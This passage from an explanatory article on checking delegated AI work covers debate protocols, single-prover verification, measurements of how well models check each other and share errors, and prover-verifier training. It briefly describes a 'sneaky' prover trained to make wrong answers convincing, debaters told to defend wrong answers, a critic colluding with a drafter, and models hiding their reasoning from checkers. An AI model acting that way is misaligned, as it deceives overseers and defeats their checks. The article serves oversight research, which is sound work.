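The second promise also has limits. The proof shows that a suitable estimator exists, but constructing it the way the proof does requires the true answers, so in practice training would have to find it some other way. The bound on the estimator's computation includes a factor of 2^(3*q*) for *q* parts. This is about a billion for ten parts and about 10⁸¹ for the 90 rulings, so the theorem offers no practical guarantee for an argument that splits into 90 parts at once. The guarantee covers the average over many questions, so the answer about one particular contract could still be wrong.

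The earlier preprint defined stability in a way that made the main theorem wrong. Three researchers who later became co-authors found and corrected the error.

### A debate that rejects fragile arguments

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) presents a simpler protocol for the same kind of stable arguments. The drafter splits its claim into parts and answers each one. The critic then calculates how sensitive the conclusion is to errors in those answers. If the sensitivity exceeds an agreed limit, the drafter loses at once. Otherwise the critic picks a part at random, with probabilities from the same calculation, and the debate continues with that part. At the bottom level, the drafter wins if its answer matches the lawyer's.

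To calculate the sensitivity, the critic gives each part a weight, so that the weights of any set of errors that would overturn the conclusion add up to at least 1. Finding the weights with the smallest total is a linear program like those described earlier. That total is the sensitivity, and it equals the smallest ρ for which the split is stable. For the court rulings, any 15 errors among the 60 favourable ones would remove the majority, so each of the 60 gets a weight of 1/15 and the total is 4.

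If the drafter reaches a false conclusion, its wrong answers have a combined weight of at least 1. A critic that picks parts in proportion to their weights therefore picks a wrong answer at least a quarter of the time, even with no information about which rulings the drafter has misreported.

If the drafter had claimed that 50 of 99 rulings were favourable, a single error would overturn the majority. Each of the 50 would need a weight of 1, so the sensitivity would be 50, and the drafter would lose if the limit were any lower. Li and colleagues consider this reasonable, because people should distrust an argument that depends on many uncertain judgements all being exactly right.

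If the argument has *d* levels, one debate catches a false claim with probability at least 1/ρ^*d*. Suppose there are three levels, each claim rests on 90 others and ρ is always 4. One debate then has at least a 1 in 64 chance of catching a false claim, so 300 debates would miss it less than 1% of the time. The lawyer would give at most 300 verdicts, while the full tree has 729,000 claims at the bottom.

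This guarantee applies to each question separately, and honesty is each debater's best strategy whatever the other does. In prover-estimator debate, by contrast, a good estimator's strategy may depend on the prover it faces. Strategies that work against any opponent should be easier to train.

Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol can do much better if it can only ask for human judgements and can't examine how they are made. In the three-level example, if each bottom claim needs its own verdict, a method that is right 99% of the time must use at least 63 human judgements. This count includes any judgements that the critic obtains or predicts for itself, so the result doesn't contradict doubly-efficient debate, where the lawyer answers one question but the critic must work through the whole review.

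### Checking without a second debater

*How to Avoid Debate* questions whether suitable debaters will be available. The two models need similar abilities and the right incentives, and one of them has to argue for the truth. The paper proposes a method with a single prover:

1. The prover carries out the whole review. It uses a hash tree to commit to the list of questions for the lawyer and the answers.
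2. It gives a cryptographic proof that the answers on the list lead to the stated conclusion. This step needs no new human judgement, so ordinary proof methods work.
3. The verifier picks entries at random. The prover reveals them, and the verifier puts the same questions to the lawyer. If any answer differs, the verifier rejects the conclusion.

The method works if the conclusion is robust, meaning it stays the same when a small share of the answers is wrong. Suppose a conclusion holds with up to 5% of the answers wrong. A dishonest prover then has to falsify more than 5% of the list to get a false conclusion accepted. If exactly 5% of the answers are false, the probability that 60 random checks all miss them is 0.95⁶⁰, or about 4.6%. The paper's formula gives 40 checks, which would miss them about 13% of the time, but the verifier can repeat the test. The number of checks doesn't depend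 on the length of the list, so 60 are as effective for a million answers as for 1,000.

The hash tree and the cryptographic proof are secure only against provers with realistic limits on computing time. The paper also describes a version that is secure against provers with unlimited computing power but needs more rounds and more communication.

Random checks can't protect a conclusion that depends on every answer. If one false answer among 1,000 makes the contract unsound, a lawyer who checks 60 clauses has only a 6% chance of finding it, and would have to check 950 for a 95% chance. *How to Avoid Debate* reports a 2025 proof by Barbara, Chiesa and Guan that no interactive proof can handle every computation with an oracle. The difficulty comes from computations like this one, whose result depends on all the oracle's answers.

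The researchers suggest that redundancy could make many tasks robust, for example by asking several people each question and using the majority answer. That would reduce the effect of lawyers' occasional mistakes, but it wouldn't make this contract robust against a dishonest prover. If three lawyers judged each clause, the list would have 3,000 answers, and the prover could reverse the verdict on one clause by falsifying two of them. With 101 lawyers per clause, it would have to falsify 51 of 101,000 answers, an even smaller share. The researchers leave open how to turn this idea into a theorem.

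A second method in the paper works only if the oracle's answers follow a polynomial of low degree, but it doesn't need a robust conclusion. The prover commits to one polynomial that encodes its questions and another that encodes the answers, and the verifier compares them with the oracle at a single random point. A database can be extended to such a polynomial, so the method might suit a review that looks up facts in a public register. But someone the verifier trusts would have to compute the polynomial's value at the random point, which could mean reading the whole register. The method doesn't suit a review that relies on a lawyer's judgement, because there is no known formula for a lawyer's verdicts.

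### Which assumptions are easier to meet?

The single-prover method and the debate protocol that rejects fragile arguments have similar restrictions. Li and colleagues show that robustness implies low sensitivity. For example, if a conclusion survives errors in 5% of 1,000 answers, overturning it takes more than 50 errors. The critic could then give each answer a weight of 1/50, so the sensitivity is at most 20. Removing the second debater therefore doesn't make fragile conclusions easier to check.

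The methods differ more in what they require of the models. With a single prover, the company must specify the whole review in advance, and the prover must answer every question in it. In the debate, the drafter can split the claim as it goes, so neither model has to write out the full argument. But the company needs a critic that follows the protocol, because a critic that colluded with the drafter could pick only parts it knew were right.

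The single-prover method seems safer when a conclusion is robust and the company can list all the questions. The company can study how the conclusion depends on the answers before it hires anyone, whereas it can't easily inspect a model's goals. But the researchers have not tested which realistic tasks are robust enough, or whether their protocols would run efficiently.

The contract that needs all 1,000 clauses isn't robust, so only doubly-efficient debate would save the lawyer much work. The company would need a drafter that can write out the full review and a critic that can find any wrong step and will report it. If the critic misses a wrong step or doesn't report it, the company gets no warning.

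The lawyer can also be wrong. If the lawyer wrongly approves clause 412 when the critic challenges it, the drafter wins the debate and the company signs a bad contract. A robust conclusion would survive a few such mistakes, but they could still lead the verifier to reject an honest prover. If the lawyer gave an inconsistent answer to 2% of questions, 60 checks would produce at least one mismatch about 70% of the time. The company would have to allow a few mismatches and check more answers to compensate.

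"Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate" suggests that future protocols might separate exact claims from uncertain ones. The drafter could prove in Lean that the contract's price formula never exceeds the cap, and use debate for the claim that courts generally enforce such caps. Neither method would suit the claim that the contract defines "reasonable notice" clearly enough, which is a matter of judgement. If the whole agreement depends on that definition, the company would do best to have the lawyer read it.

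## How well do current models check one another's work?

Most delegated reasoning comes with no proof or certificate, and few delegators can pay an expert to check every answer. They usually ask another model whether the answer is right. That model also makes mistakes, so the delegator needs to know how reliable its approval is.

### What an approval is worth

Suppose a delegate is right 80% of the time, and the checker accepts 90% of its right answers and 30% of its wrong ones. Out of 100 answers, the checker accepts 72 right ones and 6 wrong ones, so 92% of the accepted answers are right. Now suppose the checker tends to make the same mistakes as the delegate, and accepts 80% of the wrong answers. It still accepts 72 right answers but also 16 wrong ones, so only 82% of the accepted answers are right. The delegator has run an extra check and lost 12 answers, eight of them right, to raise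 accuracy by two percentage points.

The calculation is easier with odds. The delegate's answers start at 4 right to 1 wrong. Acceptance multiplies these odds by

share of right answers accepted ÷ share of wrong answers accepted.

This ratio is 3 for the first checker, which gives odds of 12 to 1, and 1.125 for the second, which gives 4.5 to 1. If the ratio is 1, approval does not change the odds.

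### Judging a stronger model

Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Variation in Verification*, had 15 models check one another's solutions to 2,347 maths problems and about 2,100 questions on general knowledge and logic, without showing them the right answers. Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of the wrong maths solutions by Llama-3.1-8B, a weak solver, but only 17% of those by Qwen3-32B, a strong one. The researchers compared the solvers on the same problems, so the difference doesn't come from Qwen3-32B failing only on harder ones.

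Weak models often contradict themselves, which a checker can spot without knowing the answer, but strong models tend to carry an early mistake consistently through the rest of the solution. In December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute reported, in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, that frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning, which gives a checker less reasoning to inspect.

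Checkers also reject more correct solutions when the problem is hard. Many solve the problem themselves and compare answers. In 39% of the wrong rejections on hard problems, the checker had made a mistake in its own solution. A judge that works this way accepts wrong answers that match its own and rejects correct answers it missed. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) found this pattern in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, where they graded models against a judge model's answers. The judges overrated models weaker than themselves and underrated stronger ones.

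Zhang, Foster and Sedoc report acceptance rates for more recent models, using the protocol from *Trust but Verify*. The prover gives an answer supported by three to five short claims. The verifier can challenge the weakest claim, repeatedly if necessary, before it accepts or rejects the answer. The table counts an answer as accepted only if the prover never changed it. GPQA Diamond is a set of graduate-level science questions.

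| Test | Prover, verifier | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | Sonnet 4.6, Haiku 4.5 | 101 of 151 (67%) | 7 of 47 (15%) | 4.5 |
| GPQA Diamond | GPT-5.4, GPT-5.4-mini | 83 of 153 (54%) | 2 of 45 (4%) | 12 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Sonnet 4.6, Haiku 4.5 | 24 of 96 (25%) | 134 of 417 (32%) | 0.8 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 158 of 215 (73%) | 110 of 298 (37%) | 2.0 |

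Haiku was useful for checking Sonnet's answers on GPQA but not on the harder exam, where only 15% of the answers it accepted were right, compared with 19% of all Sonnet's first answers. The share of accepted answers that were right on GPQA is also uncertain. It was 93.5% in the September figures, but *Trust but Verify* reported 84.2% for the same two models.

The researchers also told Sonnet to defend wrong answers on GPQA. Haiku accepted 6% of these answers, and 9% when Sonnet knew the checker was a smaller model, but that difference could be chance. Haiku accepted more of Sonnet's honest mistakes (15%), though there were only 47 of them. One likely reason is that Sonnet makes honest mistakes on hard questions, where Haiku is weak too.

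A checker can also be too strict. In *VerifierBench* (2026), 19 models wrote programs to check the work of agents. Depending on the model, these programs rejected 79% to 96% of invalid solutions but accepted only 21% to 70% of valid ones. On one group of tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol's programs rejected every attempt to fool them but accepted only 23% of valid solutions. On those tasks, a delegator that sent every rejected solution to a stronger model would pay to redo 77% of the valid ones.

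### Allowing for the checker's mistakes

Zhang, Foster and Sedoc also work out what a series of checks can guarantee when the checker is unreliable. Say a check that is done properly lets a false claim pass with probability *q*, and the checker does it properly with probability *c*. In the worst case every bungled check lets the claim through, so a false claim passes with probability

1 − *c*(1 − *q*).

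If *q* is 0.5, a perfect checker needs five checks to keep the risk of accepting a false claim below 5%. If *c* is 0.9, each check passes a false claim with probability 0.55, so the checker needs six. In the worst case, every check done incorrectly rejects a true claim, and the chance that a true claim passes all six is only 0.9⁶, or 53%. If *c* is 0.99, five checks are enough, and a true claim passes all of them at least 95% of the time. Unlike adding checks, doing each check more carefully therefore helps both to reject false claims and to accept true ones.

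In one of the paper's examples, an organizer reviews a conference schedule with 100 requirements by checking randomly chosen ones. If the schedule breaks one requirement, each check has a 1% chance of picking that requirement. With *c* at 0.9, the organizer would need more than 300 passed checks, and a faultless schedule might almost never pass that many.

The theorem holds even if the prover adapts its answers to earlier checks, but the values of *q* and *c* must be valid for any answer the prover gives. In the schedule example, *q* comes from the random choice among 100 requirements. Nobody has such a figure for a model that reads an essay and gives an opinion. The rates in the table are averages over particular questions and provers, so a more capable prover might do better against the same verifier.

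### Does a critic help the judge?

The theory of debate assumes that a second model can expose errors the judge would miss. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested this assumption with five pairs of a stronger debater and a weaker judge, on 976 programming problems and 120 visual logic puzzles. A proposer gave a solution and argued for it, and a critic said whether it agreed and why. In the comparison condition, the proposer argued alone. The researchers scored the judges by macro-F1, which gives equal weight to recognizing right and wrong answers.

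| Task | Debater, judge | Effect of the critic, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Logic | Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | +15.7 |
| Logic | Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | +14.0 |
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | +14.0, or +7.3 with simpler instructions |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | +1.4 (within chance) |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | −0.2 (within chance) |

In the three pairs that gained, the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge tested the critic's objections. A good objection gave the judge something concrete to test, such as an input on which the program fails. These judges accepted 7 to 10 percentage points fewer of the wrong solutions and rejected about as many right ones as before. In the other two pairs, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge tended to summarize the critic's opinion instead of checking it. Elasky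 and colleagues acknowledge that five pairs are too few to establish this explanation.

Removing the rebuttals made no measurable difference, so a delegator could save money by asking for a single critique. That result applies to judging a finished answer, and the experiment did not test whether rebuttals help when training models with debate.

People may gain more from debate than models do. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) had copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debate claims about ten little-known technologies. Human judges chose between two statements before and after reading a debate, and their accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. Random guessing would have scored 50%, so more than half of the gain could have come from people merely doubting a wrong first guess. But accuracy fell from 51.3% to 48.8% when people questioned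 a single model, which argued for the wrong statement half the time. Combining several people's verdicts in a weighted vote after a debate worked best, raising accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%.

Among the model judges, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.8% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a drop that could be due to chance. Both models already got most of the answers right, so they had less room to improve than the people did.

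### How often models fail together

A model from another company may not catch the first model's mistakes, because different models often make the same ones. Kim, Garg and colleagues examined the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions, each with three wrong options. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked at random among the wrong options. More accurate models agreed more often when both were wrong, even if they came from different companies.

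A well-designed wrong answer will attract even models that have nothing in common, so random picking is a weak baseline for judging shared errors. In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (2026) accounted for this by estimating how tempting each wrong answer was to other models. Across 38 models and ten tests, pairs still shared more errors than this estimate predicted. The excess was about half as large for the least similar pairs as for the most similar. Tieman and Markou measured similarity by how much repeated structure a file compressor found in two models' answers to unrelated prompts. A delegator could therefore use the method to choose a checker without access to either model's weights.

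Strong judges share errors too. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) asked GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 to pick the better of two responses in 400 cases. Each was right 91% to 93% of the time, but they erred together 7.7 times as often as they would have if their errors were independent. Two judges that each err in 8% of cases would both err in 0.64% of cases if their errors were independent, and 7.7 times that is about 5%. A second judge would therefore repeat about three in five of the first one's mistakes.

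The researchers express this as an effective number of independent judges,

*n* ÷ (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ),

where *n* is the number of judges and ρ is the average correlation between their errors. With ρ at 0.56, the three judges count as 1.4. Their majority vote was right 93.3% of the time, hardly better than one judge alone. On a second set of 300 cases, about safety, the vote scored 68% and the average judge 71%.

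Adding weaker judges makes the errors more varied but doesn't guarantee a more accurate vote. When Hossain and colleagues added five small open models to six frontier models, the effective number of judges rose from 1.9 to 3.8. The vote's accuracy rose from 90.0% to 91.5%, still below that of the three judges above.

The problem also appears in professional work. In *ClinEdge* (2026), seven medical AI systems examined 32 difficult patient cases, and all seven failed on 11 of them. On one hip X-ray, every system missed the same second fracture. No system expressed uncertainty on any case it failed, so a doctor who consulted a second system would often have received the same wrong answer with the same confidence.

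Some apparent shared errors are problems with the answer key. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) examined six problems on which four models gave the same answer but it didn't match the key. In two, the models were right but had written the answer in a different form. In another, they gave an energy per mole and the key listed the same energy per gram. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) also mentions a question on which all four models contradicted the key. These cases make models look more alike than they are, though the missed fracture shows that many shared errors are real.

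Whether to use a checker from another model family or a stronger one depends on the task. *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal* (2026) found that on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, a model of the same size from another family detected errors as well as a much stronger model did. On TriviaQA, which requires recalling facts without answer options, a stronger checker did better, presumably because it had learned more of the facts.

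### Choosing among many answers

A delegator can also request many answers and let a checker choose. This works well if the checker is nearly perfect, as a proof assistant is. Suppose a delegate has a 1% chance of solving a hard problem on each attempt. In 64 independent attempts, it has a 47% chance of producing at least one right answer. But a checker that accepts 90% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones would on average accept 0.6 right answers and 19 wrong ones. An accepted answer picked at random would be right about 3% of the time.

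Zhou and colleagues sampled 64 solutions to each problem and kept those that a checker accepted. On 181 fairly easy maths problems, using GPT-4o as the checker shrank the accuracy gap between Gemma2-9B and Gemma2-27B from 10.3 percentage points to 2.5. The strongest solvers gained much less, because GPT-4o missed more of their errors. On the hardest problems and with the strongest solvers, GPT-4o was little better than Qwen2.5-7B, a far smaller checker. All these models date from 2024 and 2025. The researchers measured the average accuracy of the accepted solutions, so a method that picked the best of them could do better.

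A majority vote can choose an answer without a checker, but it fails when models share errors. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models on legal questions. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but the majority was right on 84.3%, less than the best single model's 90.5%. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

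### Training a model to be checkable

Instead of improving the checker, developers can train a delegate to write solutions that are easier to check. In prover-verifier training, a strong prover and a weaker verifier take turns learning:

1. The prover learns two roles. In the helpful role it tries to give a right answer with a convincing solution, and in the sneaky role it tries to make a wrong answer convincing.
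2. The verifier trains on both kinds of solution, with the right answers as a guide, until it gets better at telling them apart.
3. The prover trains again against the improved verifier, and the cycle repeats.

The verifier learns from examples, unlike the hand-written verifier of a self-proving model, so its soundness is something to measure rather than a theorem.

Kirchner and colleagues applied this method to school mathematics in 2024. People checking under time pressure found the prover's solutions easier to follow, but the prover solved only 60% of the problems, compared with 80% for a model trained only to be right. The researchers called this loss the legibility tax. At 60% accuracy, the odds that an answer is right before any check are 1.5 to 1 instead of 4 to 1. To make 92% of accepted answers right, the verifier would need to be about 8 times as likely to accept a right answer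 as a wrong one, instead of about 3 times.

Later in 2024, Hammond and Adam-Day trained verifiers to question a prover over several rounds, a method they call neural interactive proofs. GPT-4o played the provers and GPT-4o-mini the verifier, which had to decide whether a program matched its description. Half of the programs contained a planted bug, typically an edit of about seven characters. The two best protocols, one with a single prover and one with two provers that couldn't communicate, made the verifier about 11% more accurate than one trained alone. The verifier trained alone also improved a lot when the researchers changed the training method, so the questioning may account for only part of the gain.

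*Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) proposes using one model to solve problems and another to make the solutions checkable. The solver learns only to find right answers. The translator then learns to rewrite each solution so that the verifier can check it, without changing the answer. On 1,024 school mathematics problems, the solver was right 57.0% of the time and the translated solutions were right 56.9% of the time, compared with 22.3% for a prover trained in the ordinary way.

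This comparison probably exaggerates the benefit. Kim and Lee note that the ordinary prover could not reason before writing its solution, which may have caused some of its errors. The solver and translator were built on Llama-2-7b-chat, a small model from 2023. Nobody tested whether people found the rewritten solutions easier to check. The translator also preserves the solver's mistakes, so 43% of the rewritten solutions end in a wrong answer that the verifier must catch.
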